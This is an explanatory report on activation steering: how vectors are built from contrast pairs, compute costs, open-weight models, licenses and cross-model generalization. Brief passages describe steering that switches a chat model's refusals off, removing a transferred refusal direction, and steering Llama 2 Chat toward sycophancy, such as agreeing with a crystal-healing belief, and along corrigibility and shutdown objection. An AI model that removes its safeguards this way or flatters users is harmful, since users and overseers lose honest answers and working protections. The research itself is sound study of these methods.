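# How open models, free software and mentorship programs let activation steering spread among small research teams

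## What is activation steering, and what does a team need to do it?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. The researcher does not retrain the model and can leave the request unchanged. Partway through the computation, the researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state. Depending on the vector, the text can become warmer or angrier, or drift to the subject of weddings. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), a theoretical paper on the method, cites work in which a single vector switches a chat model's refusals on or off.

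### Inside a forward pass

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model works with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Training produces the weights, which then stay the same whatever text goes in. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. The model uses its weights to compute activations from each text. The activations differ from input to input and are lost when the run ends unless somebody saves them.

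*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, predicts the next token. The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward part, which works on each token position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. This process is called a forward pass, and the model repeats it for each new token it generates.

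Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, which is 1,600 numbers wide in GPT-2-XL and can be tens of thousands wide in large models.

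Steering relies on this property. If each layer just adds a vector to a total, a person with access to the total can add one too.

### The wedding example

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure with a toy example that a small, grant-funded team had first published in a forum post earlier that year. The user's prompt is "I love dogs". The software splits it into three tokens and puts a start-of-text marker in front, giving four positions, each with its own residual stream. To keep the arithmetic readable, each stream here is one number wide instead of 1,600. Just before layer 6, the four streams are −10, 20, 35 and 5.

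Suppose a researcher wants the model to bring up weddings. The researcher runs one more forward pass, on the word "wedding" alone. This input has two positions, the start marker and the word, and their streams hold −10 and 36 just before layer 6. The researcher saves, or "caches", these two values, which are the steering vector.

Then the researcher runs the model on "I love dogs" again, pauses it just before layer 6, adds −10 to the first stream and 36 to the second, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. A coefficient sets the strength by multiplying both additions. It is 1 in this example, and raising it to 2 would change the additions to −20 and 72.

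| Just before layer 6 | Start marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Cached "wedding" values | −10 | 36 | – | – |
| Steered, coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Steered, coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

The prediction after "dogs" changes even though we didn't edit the streams at "love" and "dogs", because attention in layer 6 and above carries information from the altered positions to the later ones. The numbers are illustrative, but the real procedure differs only in the width of the streams. When Turner and colleagues tried a wedding vector on GPT-2-XL itself, the output was about weddings more than 90 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2 percent without the vector.

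A single word is usually a poor source for a steering vector. The activations for "Love" also reflect unrelated features of the prompt, such as its being one word long. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" removes much of what the two prompts share. Two prompts that differ mainly in the trait of interest form a contrast pair. The team lists "Love" alone among its failures, but "Love" minus "Hate" worked when added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens and keeps "Love" whole, so the team padded the shorter prompt with a space. The start marker's activations are identical in both runs, so they cancel, and the paired vector leaves the first stream unchanged. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The best of thirty samples from the steered model continued with "you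 are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues were surprised that the model still produced readable English. In most programs, adding a number to an intermediate value would yield garbage, and nothing in GPT-2's training prepared it for the operation. Their explanation is that the model represents features of a text as directions in the space of activations, and that the direction from hate to love stays roughly the same across many texts. This fits the result of one of their checks, in which a random vector scaled to the size of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector hardly changed the character of the output. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its size.

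### The two formulas

In general form, the method comes down to an average and an addition. Take N contrast pairs, each with a prompt p⁺ that shows the trait and a prompt p⁻ that shows its absence or opposite. Write h_l(p) for the residual stream at layer l, at a chosen token position, when the model processes prompt p. The steering vector is the mean difference:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_l(p_i^{+}) - h_l(p_i^{-})\right]$$

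Steering then replaces the stream at that layer, during a run on some other text, with

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,v_l$$

where c is the coefficient. A negative c pushes the output away from the trait.

The "Love" minus "Hate" vector uses a single pair (N = 1), but keeps a separate difference for each token position. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any one choice of words. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with two different endings, the letter of the answer that shows the trait and the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, averaged the differences, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

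The results varied by behavior. On Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights, the researchers built a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change the model. Adding it with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding a sycophancy vector built the same way should have raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

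The formulas have hardly changed since. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives them for one pair and for a set. Gao, Peng and colleagues still used them in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* in August 2026, on four downloadable models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each.

### What an experiment needs, and what it can do without

A team needs a model's weights and a machine that can run the model. It also needs a hook, a short piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen layer. The hook copies the activations while the team is making a vector. During steering, it adds c·v to the activations and passes them on.

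The team then needs prompts. One pair can be enough, and Turner and colleagues report finding most of their example pairs within minutes. The team must also choose a layer and a coefficient, usually by trying a grid of values. For GPT-2-XL, the grid usually covered layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Middle layers tend to work best. Too large a coefficient can make the output incoherent. One wedding vector, added with a coefficient of 100, produced broken sentences about "the being of it".

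Finally, a team needs a way to score the model's output, which takes more thought than the other requirements. For a topic, the team can count related words; the wedding experiments used a list of nine, from "bride" to "honeymoon". For a trait such as sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues measured the model's answers to 50 questions they had held back, and had GPT-4 rate longer replies on a scale from 1 to 10. A team also has to check whether steering makes the output worse in other ways. In *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, a later version of the GPT-2-XL paper, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) report that the "Love" minus "Hate" vector cut the toxicity score of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 0.127 to 0.101 on a standard set of prompts. But the prose also became less natural, as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 16.0 to 20.4.

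Even a clear gain in test scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues computed vectors from questions about social norms, then kept the vectors fixed while changing which letter stood for which answer. The vectors' effect followed the old letter more than the answer's meaning. On another dataset, of moral judgments, it mostly followed the meaning. A team that tests its vector only on questions in the original format could not tell these two effects apart.

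Steering mainly lets a team avoid training a model. To train or fine-tune a model, a team uses gradient descent. The software runs a text forward through the network, measures the error, works backward to find how each weight contributed to it, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. The backward pass takes extra memory and time. Steering vectors predate the 2023 work, but when Subramani, Suresh and Peters extracted them from a language model in 2022, they had to run gradient descent again for each one. The mean-difference recipe needs only forward passes, so any machine that can run the model can also steer it.

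The team also doesn't have to hire people to label thousands of outputs, because whoever writes a contrast pair has already decided which prompt counts as positive. Still, "no human labels" slightly overstates the savings, since Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a collection that people at Anthropic had already written by hand and published.

### Why an interface that returns only text is not enough

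The weights are the ingredient a small team cannot make itself. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. The activations are computed on the company's machines, and the user never sees them. This rules out both formulas, because the user can neither read the activations to compute the vector nor change them to add it. Turner and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. A company could build an interface that allowed access to its model's activations, but the commercial interfaces of the time generally did not.

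The GPT-2-XL team roughly tested whether a prompt could replace the vector by comparing a wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of the text. Both made sentences about weddings easier for the model to predict, by similar amounts: perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value with the vector and to 0.890 with the word. On sentences about the shipping industry, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994 of normal, while the word raised it to 1.132. This shows that adding a vector is a different operation from adding a word to the text, but not that steering beats good prompting, since an instruction would probably have been a better prompt than a single noun.

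*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* states this as a theorem. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target, and the question here is whether the function from prompts to internal states reaches the steered ones. Under assumptions that the paper presents as practical, almost surely no prompt, however long or strange, puts the model in the same state as steering does. The theorem covers only internal states, so a prompt might still produce similar text. But a researcher with only text access cannot redo a steering experiment by searching for an equivalent prompt. For safety work, the paper warns that breaking a model's safeguards by steering does not by itself mean that a prompt exists which would break them.

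### Central coordination

Central coordination means one body sets the research agenda, divides the work among teams and controls the resources. The large collaborations that build and run particle detectors come close to this. A foundation that funds many projects without choosing their questions does not meet the definition, and neither does a free software library that many teams happen to use.

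From 2023, activation steering spread through forum posts, student projects and university papers, and no laboratory or consortium played a central role. We need to explain how so many small teams were able to adopt it, and whether they did so because of its low cost.

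## How much computing does a steering experiment take?

Extracting a steering vector from a model with 7 billion weights takes between one and five minutes on a single graphics card, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. If the card rents for $2 an hour, that costs less than 20 cents. A whole research project costs much more, and most of the additional spending comes after the team has its vector.

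### Memory

To run at full speed, a GPU needs the model's weights in its own memory. Researchers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes (GB).

| Weights | Memory at 2 bytes per weight | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2-XL) | 3 GB | An ordinary gaming card |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | One 24 GB card |
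| 13 billion | 26 GB | One 48 GB card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Two 80 GB cards |

Steering adds little to the memory needed to run the model. The residual stream of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 is 4,096 numbers wide, so a steering vector takes up 8 kilobytes. A team that saves activations from 2,000 prompts at all 32 layers, at one token position each, needs about half a gigabyte. Generating answers takes more because the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, at roughly half a megabyte per token. Fifty answers of 200 tokens, generated at once, add 5 GB. The total, including the model's weights, is about 19 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB card.

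*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for studying large models, puts the practical limit on model size for a laboratory with high-end 80 GB GPUs at about 70 billion weights. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, spread over several machines, and a trillion-weight model needs about twice that.

### Operations

For each token, a forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore performs about 2NT operations on T tokens of text, and the time this takes is

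$$t \approx \frac{2NT}{S}$$

where S is the number of operations per second that the GPU actually sustains. (The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which is small for short prompts.) Manufacturers advertise peak speeds above 100 trillion operations per second for the cards discussed here, but real programs reach only a fraction of the peak. The estimates below assume 50 trillion.

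The largest datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used had 1,000 contrast pairs, or 2,000 prompts. If each prompt is 100 tokens long, the model has to process 200,000 tokens. A model with 7 billion weights needs 2.8 quadrillion operations to do this, which take 56 seconds. Their smallest dataset, 290 pairs for corrigibility, would take 16 seconds. A team can get a vector for every layer without extra forward passes, because each pass goes through all the layers.

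A single pair of prompts takes almost no computing. "Love" and "Hate" come to six tokens in GPT-2-XL, counting the start markers and padding. Processing them takes 18 billion operations, or less than a millisecond of arithmetic.

### How the estimates compare with measured times

*Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a 2024 blog post on vgel.me, has the best public timing of a complete extraction, with a log of each step. The author built an honesty vector for Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, from pairs of prompts that told the model to act as an honest or an untruthful person. The forward passes took 48 seconds for 147 batches. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the differences between the pairs vary most, was run separately for 31 layers and took another 20 seconds. The mean-difference formula needs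 only an average, so it would avoid nearly all of those 20 seconds.

The log counts batches, not prompts, so comparing it with the rule requires some assumptions. If each batch held 32 prompts of about 30 tokens, there were 4,704 prompts. That total fits how the author built the dataset, which was by cutting off each of about 300 short facts at many different points. Under these assumptions, the rule predicts about 40 seconds.

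Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, a closely related operation that copies activations from one run into another instead of adding a vector. They used one batch of 32 short sentences on a machine with H100 GPUs, which are among the faster ones for this work. Their software took 0.073 seconds with GPT-2-XL and 0.335 seconds with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Assuming two forward passes per example and 16 tokens per sentence, the rule gives estimates of 0.06 and 0.33 seconds.

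| Measurement | Estimate | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty vector, Mistral-7B, forward passes only | 40 s | 48 s |
| Patching 32 examples, GPT-2-XL | 0.06 s | 0.073 s |
| Patching 32 examples, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 s | 0.335 s |
| Patching 32 examples, Gemma 7B | 0.35 s | 0.227 s |
| One vector, Llama 2 7B, up to 1,000 pairs | up to 56 s | about 5 min |

The close agreement in the first three rows is partly luck, because the prompt lengths and the speed are guesses. The last two rows give a fairer idea of the error. Gemma 7B, which despite its name has about 8.5 billion weights, ran faster than the slightly smaller Llama. Panickssery and colleagues report about five minutes per vector, at least five times the estimate. Loading the model, or running prompts one at a time instead of in batches, could explain some of the gap. The rule is still accurate enough for planning, since a team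 only needs to know whether an experiment will take minutes or hours.

Loading the model can take longer than the experiment. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, reading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into memory took 6 seconds, about 18 times as long as the patching. With TransformerLens, another library for this kind of work, loading took more than 20 seconds because the software first converts the weights to a standard format. A researcher who keeps the model in memory can test many vectors after loading it once.

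### What hardware did the researchers use?

Three steering papers published between 2023 and 2026 list their hardware, and each team extracted and applied its vectors on a single graphics card. The most recent, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026), was a collaboration between universities in Hanoi and Singapore.

| Paper | Example of a model steered | Memory for its weights | Card |
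|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2-XL | 3 GB | RTX A5000, 24 GB |
| Panickssery and colleagues (2023) | Llama 2 13B | 26 GB | L40, 48 GB |
| Pham and colleagues (2026) | Gemma 2 9B | 18 GB | H100, 96 GB |

Three papers are too few to establish what is typical, but the memory column shows that in each case the card had more memory than the model required. Turner and colleagues used an A5000, a card for desktop workstations, in a machine with 32 GB of ordinary memory. They also repeated their experiments on a 13-billion-weight Llama model, whose weights take up 26 GB at 16 bits and would not have fitted on that card. They must have used another machine, compressed the weights or kept part of the model in ordinary memory.

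A team doesn't need to own a GPU. Panickssery and colleagues rented theirs through vast.ai, an online marketplace for GPU time. Rates depend on the card and the provider, but at an illustrative $2 an hour, the 68 seconds in the Mistral log would cost 4 cents and a five-minute Llama 2 vector would cost 17 cents. Vectors for all seven behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues studied would cost about $1.20.

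### How much cheaper is steering than fine-tuning?

Steering saves a lot of memory compared with fine-tuning, but less time than one might expect.

To fine-tune all of a model's weights, a GPU must hold a gradient for each weight, a number giving the direction in which to adjust it. Adam, the most common algorithm for this, also keeps two running averages per weight, and most teams keep an extra 32-bit copy of the weights for accuracy. A typical setup uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the averages and the copy. A model with 7 billion weights then needs 112 GB, eight times as much as for steering, and one with 13 billion needs 208 GB. The activations saved for the backward pass take additional memory. A team with one 24 GB card can steer the 7-billion-weight model but cannot fine-tune it this way.

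The difference in time is smaller. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, compared with 2 for a forward pass alone. But extracting a vector from contrast pairs requires running each question twice, once with each answer, while fine-tuning uses only the answer the team wants. For one pass through the same 1,000 questions, fine-tuning should therefore take only about 1.5 times as many operations as extracting the vector.

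Panickssery and colleagues measured a larger gap. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples took them 10 minutes on two L40 GPUs, or 20 GPU-minutes, while making a steering vector took less than five GPU-minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, fine-tuning would cost about 67 cents and the vector less than 17 cents, a difference too small to determine which method most teams choose.

They managed with two 48 GB cards partly because they used stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. In its basic form, stochastic gradient descent keeps no running averages. They also used ZeRO, a tool that divides the data needed for training between cards. Another way to save memory is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. This removes most of the memory needed for gradients and averages. So the eightfold gap applies to full fine-tuning with Adam, and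 a team with one modest card had alternatives to steering.

Fine-tuning also had a stronger effect in several cases. On multiple-choice questions about "myopic reward", the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later, steering barely changed the average probability of the myopic answer, from 0.75 to 0.73, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.99. The two methods had nearly equal effects on questions about corrigibility, where steering raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.64 to 0.91 and fine-tuning raised it to 0.93.

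Steering has a clearer advantage when a researcher wants to try many variations, because changing the coefficient requires no new training. Panickssery and colleagues had to fine-tune separate models for and against each behavior. Each model takes up 14 GB if saved in full, compared with 8 KB for a vector.

### Where the larger costs come from

Extraction gives vectors for every layer at once, but the team has to test each layer and coefficient separately. Panickssery and colleagues tried all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B with coefficients of 1 and −1 on 50 questions, which makes 3,200 forward passes for each behavior. This still takes little compute because the model only had to choose between A and B. At 100 tokens per question, all 3,200 passes would take 90 seconds by the rule.

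Generating free text is slower because the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each new token. A card that reads 900 GB per second needs about 16 milliseconds to read 14 GB of weights, so it can generate at most about 64 tokens per second for a single answer, even if it does arithmetic faster.

The grid for GPT-2-XL has 19 layers and 18 coefficients, counting every whole number, or 342 settings in all. A team that tried them all on a 7-billion-weight model, with 50 answers of 100 tokens at each setting, would generate 1.7 million tokens. Generating the answers one after another would take more than seven hours and cost about $15. If the team changes only the code, so that the GPU works on all 50 answers together, each reading of the weights serves all of them, and the sweep takes about nine minutes and costs 30 cents. Turner and colleagues also found that good settings carried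 over from one vector to another, so a team doesn't need a full sweep each time.

Comparing methods multiplies these numbers. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied which texts and token positions give the best vectors. Their first comparison covered six ways of choosing texts and positions, three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee or sounding angry. They turned the activations into vectors by five methods on two of the models and by four on the third, which makes 1,680 combinations. For each combination, they searched over the layer that supplied the activations, the layer that received the vector and the strength. With five values for each, they would have 210,000 settings to test. At ten seconds per setting, the work would take more than 580 GPU-hours and cost almost $1,200. The company Yixin Group provided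 the computing for the study.

Scoring the answers can require a bigger machine than steering the model. Ye and colleagues used a model with 14 billion weights to judge whether each answer showed the target behavior and was still readable, and a 27-billion-weight model to check the scores. At 2 bytes per weight, the judges need 28 and 54 GB of memory, while the largest steered model needs about 18 GB. Teams can instead pay for a commercial model by the word. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4, and needed 3,150 ratings just to compare steering with fine-tuning, because they tested seven behaviors under nine combinations of training and steering, with 50 answers for each.

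Even the GPT-2-XL project, which could make a vector from two short prompts in a fraction of a second, ran at least one large test. To check whether the wedding vector affected unrelated text, the team sampled 300,000 web documents and measured how well the model predicted their sentences with and without the vector. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, this took around 10 hours of GPU time at the assumed speed, or $20.

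People's time was probably the largest cost. Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, had several striking results within an hour of first using the technique. Gavin Leech, who joined as a co-author, logged 190 hours on the paper, nearly five weeks of full-time work. He designed experiments and figures, formalized the algorithm, reviewed the literature and wrote the main text based on the earlier forum post. The later version lists six other authors, whose hours are not included in the 190. Running a GPU for all of Leech's hours would have cost $380 at $2 an hour, while the same time at a wage of $30 an hour would have cost $5,700.

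Some of the work went into checks that are hard to automate and that cheaper GPUs would not have shortened much. The GPT-2-XL team asked an outside researcher to find good settings for generating text with the unmodified model, without revealing the settings it had used. The researcher chose different ones, and the team reran all its example outputs with them. Panickssery and colleagues read through a sample of GPT-4's ratings and compared them with their own.

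## Which models could small teams steer, and which are out of reach?

Small teams got the weights they needed for steering from companies. Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba published language models they had paid to train. Nearly every release included a version that fits on a single graphics card.

| Model | Released | Sizes (billions of weights) | License |
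|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.1 to 1.5 | Modified MIT |
| Llama | February 2023 | 7 to 65 | Research only, by application |
| Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Llama 2 Community License |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 7 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 | Summer 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1 to 27 | Gemma Terms of Use |
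| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 | Apache 2.0 |

### From completing text to answering a user

OpenAI trained GPT-2-XL to predict the next token of web pages and didn't train it further as an assistant, so it only continues text. Researchers could steer the topic and mood of its writing, but not much else. It would make little sense to ask whether it flatters its users, for example, because it has no settled role in which it answers them. Turner and colleagues tried a range of topics besides weddings, with 100 steered and 100 ordinary completions for each, and had GPT-3.5 judge which were on topic. With a coefficient of 2, steering made the text 5 to 20 percent more relevant on every topic except art.

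The first Llama models answered factual questions well enough for researchers to measure whether steering made the answers more truthful. Alex Turner, first author of the GPT-2-XL paper, describes this work in a 2024 post, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same technique in 2023 and used it to make a "truth vector" for Llama. Adding the vector also raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

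Llama 2 Chat gave researchers many more behaviors to steer. Meta had trained it further, partly on human ratings of its replies, to act as an assistant, so researchers could try to change how it agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, refused a request or objected to being shut down. In one example from Turner's post, a user says they believe in the healing power of crystals and asks whether the model does too. Without steering, the 13-billion-weight model gave a neutral reply. It became skeptical when the team steered it away from sycophancy, and answered "Yes, I share your belief" when they steered it toward sycophancy.

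The team also used another company's model, Claude 2, to count sycophantic replies from the 7-billion-weight version. It rated 8 percent of replies as sycophantic without the vector, 22 percent when the team added it, and 1 percent when they subtracted it. This effect is clearer than the one Panickssery and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions with the 13-billion-weight model.

Because Meta published Llama 2 Chat in several sizes, a team could also check whether a result held on a larger model trained in much the same way, and sometimes it didn't. The post describes a "hallucination vector", built to control how often the model makes things up. On the 7-billion-weight model, a coefficient of −2.5 reduced invented answers, though the model also declined to answer a few more real questions. On the 13-billion-weight model, the results were so erratic that Turner could not tell whether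 the analysis had gone wrong or the technique didn't work there.

### Smaller models and borrowed features

The French company Mistral first released Mistral-7B as a bare download link. Mistral said the model beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark the company tried. If so, a team with a 24 GB card could match the quality of a model too large to fit on it. The permissive license and small size suited people working alone, such as the blogger at vgel.me who wrote about honesty vectors.

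With Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, researchers no longer had to compute every steering vector themselves. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, many of which a person can interpret. Training one takes far more computing than averaging a few hundred activations, but a team can download one already trained. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights to around mid-2024 in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, about when these two model families came out.

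*ActivationReasoning* (2025) shows how a team can steer a model with an autoencoder that someone else trained. The researchers attached an autoencoder that the nonprofit EleutherAI had trained for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 23. It has about 262,000 features, 64 times the residual stream's width of 4,096 numbers. Each feature has a vector of that width, which is what the feature contributes to the stream. The researchers picked one vector by hand for "true" and one for "false", and steered with a strength of 0.5. They did the same on Gemma 2 9B with a Gemma Scope autoencoder and a strength of 0.4.

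Steering with a sparse autoencoder works only on models for which somebody has already trained one. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods on Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They could run a rival method that depends on sparse autoencoders only on Gemma 2, because they knew of suitable autoencoders only for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

Llama 3.1 also had a version with 405 billion weights, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as the leading open-weight model of its time. Anyone could download it, but its weights take up 810 GB of memory at 16 bits each.

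### Other languages and a different design

The models of 2025 handle many languages, so researchers could steer which language a model writes in. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the beginning of a short story in one language and tried to make them finish it in another by steering alone. The models had 1 to 9 billion weights and included Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 8B. To build a vector from English to Hindi, the researchers applied the mean-difference formula to the last words of 997 sentences that exist in both languages. A steered ending counted as a success only if it was in the right language, read fluently and was closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one.

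Qwen 3 also gave small teams access to a mixture-of-experts design, which many of the largest models use. Each layer has multiple feedforward parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it needs as much memory as an ordinary model of its size (60 GB) but only about a tenth of the arithmetic. Feng and colleagues tested their steering method on this model as well as on ordinary ones.

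### What the licenses allowed

The first Llama had the most restrictive terms of the models in the table. Researchers had to apply for access, Meta approved them case by case, and the license prohibited commercial use. The weights leaked online within about two weeks, so people who had never applied could get them.

Llama 2 replaced the application with a short form and allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission, but this didn't affect students. The license also prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models, which could have affected a team that wanted to train its own scoring model on steered replies. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1. Google's Gemma terms prohibit certain uses and require anyone who shares a modified model to pass on the restrictions. Mistral-7B and Qwen 3 have an Apache license, which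 allows almost anything, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the legal notices.

None of these licenses prohibits reading or changing a model's activations for research. Steering papers tend to mention the licenses only in an appendix, and sometimes get them wrong. *Angular Steering* (2025) lists an Apache license for every Qwen2.5 model it used, including the one with 3 billion weights, which Alibaba released for non-commercial use only. Pham and colleagues used the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions and correctly list both Apache and the separate Qwen Research License. The mistake in *Angular Steering* has no consequences for a university experiment, but it could for a company that relied on the paper.

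The eight models in the language study came with six licenses. The license for the Tiny Aya model excludes commercial use. Michaelov and colleagues also note that the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models do not officially support Chinese, and that they tested these models in Chinese only for research. The licenses affected who could build a product from this work more than who could do the research.

### What a shared model makes comparable

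When two teams download the same weights, layer 15 is the same layer for both, and one team can use a vector that the other has saved. With the same prompts and settings, their unsteered models should also get nearly the same scores, so a team can copy results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning every older method.

Feng and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, which they describe as the backbone of many related studies. Their method changes at most 100 individual numbers among the activations, whereas the mean-difference method changes all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. For comparison, they took scores from previous papers for the unsteered model and three older methods on three sets of commonsense questions. On the set of yes-or-no questions, the unsteered model answered 70.5 percent correctly, the mean-difference method 75.0 percent, and the better of the two versions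 of their method 76.3 percent.

Copied scores are comparable only if the prompts and scoring also match. Feng and colleagues used the experimental setup of one of the papers whose scores they copied, which makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Comparisons between methods are much weaker when the models differ. Turner and colleagues reused another group's results when comparing ways to reduce toxic text. On OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, their steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, and the best rival method on the same model reached 0.122. The same table lists a score of 0.128 for a method called FUDGE, but FUDGE ran on a medium-sized GPT-2, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between it and steering is due to the method rather than the model.

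The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of method. Feng and colleagues tested steering on five sets of reasoning and math questions. Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 56.0 percent without steering and 61.3 percent with their best method, while Gemma 2 9B averaged 78.2 percent without steering.

### What a few small models leave unknown

Once a model has tools and published scores, other researchers have a reason to choose it again. *Pando* (2026), a test of methods for explaining model decisions, required 720 separately fine-tuned models. The researchers made all of them from Gemma 2 2B because it allowed fast iteration and worked with existing tools, including Gemma Scope. Those are sensible reasons for any one project, but if most teams choose this way, research will concentrate on a few models and the field will learn little about the rest.

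Those few models are not a representative sample either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that models are built for particular commercial or research interests, and that hardly anyone trains them to cover the range of possible models. It names two exceptions, Pythia and OLMo 2, which are open families that let researchers compare training runs. Interpretability, the wider study of how models work inside, has the same problem. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered three families: one type of image model, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that its findings may not carry over to realistic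 use.

Steering results depend on the model, as a comparison by Michaelov and colleagues shows. They tested the mean-difference method against a newer one called LiSeCo, which uses a classifier to find the smallest change that moves the activations into the region for the target language. LiSeCo did better on five of the eight models, the two methods did about equally well on Qwen 3, and the mean-difference method did better on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. A team with only one of these models could have concluded that either method was better or that they were about equal, depending on which model it had.

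Feng and colleagues' results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Their method has two versions, one for the attention part of each layer and one for the feedforward part. The feedforward version averaged 1.7 points higher on Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.1 points higher on Gemma 2 9B, but the attention version averaged 1.7 points higher on Qwen 3 8B. If they had tested only Llama and Gemma, they would have had good reason to recommend the feedforward version in general.

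Size may not be the most important difference between models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit (groups of components that together carry out a task) in six models. A model's attention design predicted the structure of its circuits better than its number of weights did. In older designs, each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) computes its own "keys" and "values", which determine which tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. In newer designs, groups of heads share keys and values. The newer models had compact circuits of one or two heads, and disabling those heads broke the behavior cleanly. In the older models, the circuits were spread out and changed with the input. The small Llama 2 models have the older design, while Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 have the newer one. The paper gives a reason for caution about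 applying steering results from Llama 2 to later models, but it studied circuits rather than steering vectors, so it doesn't show that those results fail there.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues at the University of Houston. They tried to transfer the direction that controls refusal in one model's activations to another model. They ran both models on the same ordinary, unlabeled prompts and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They then used the map to translate the refusal direction, and tested the result by adding it to the second model's activations and by removing it from them. The experiments covered 110 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights.

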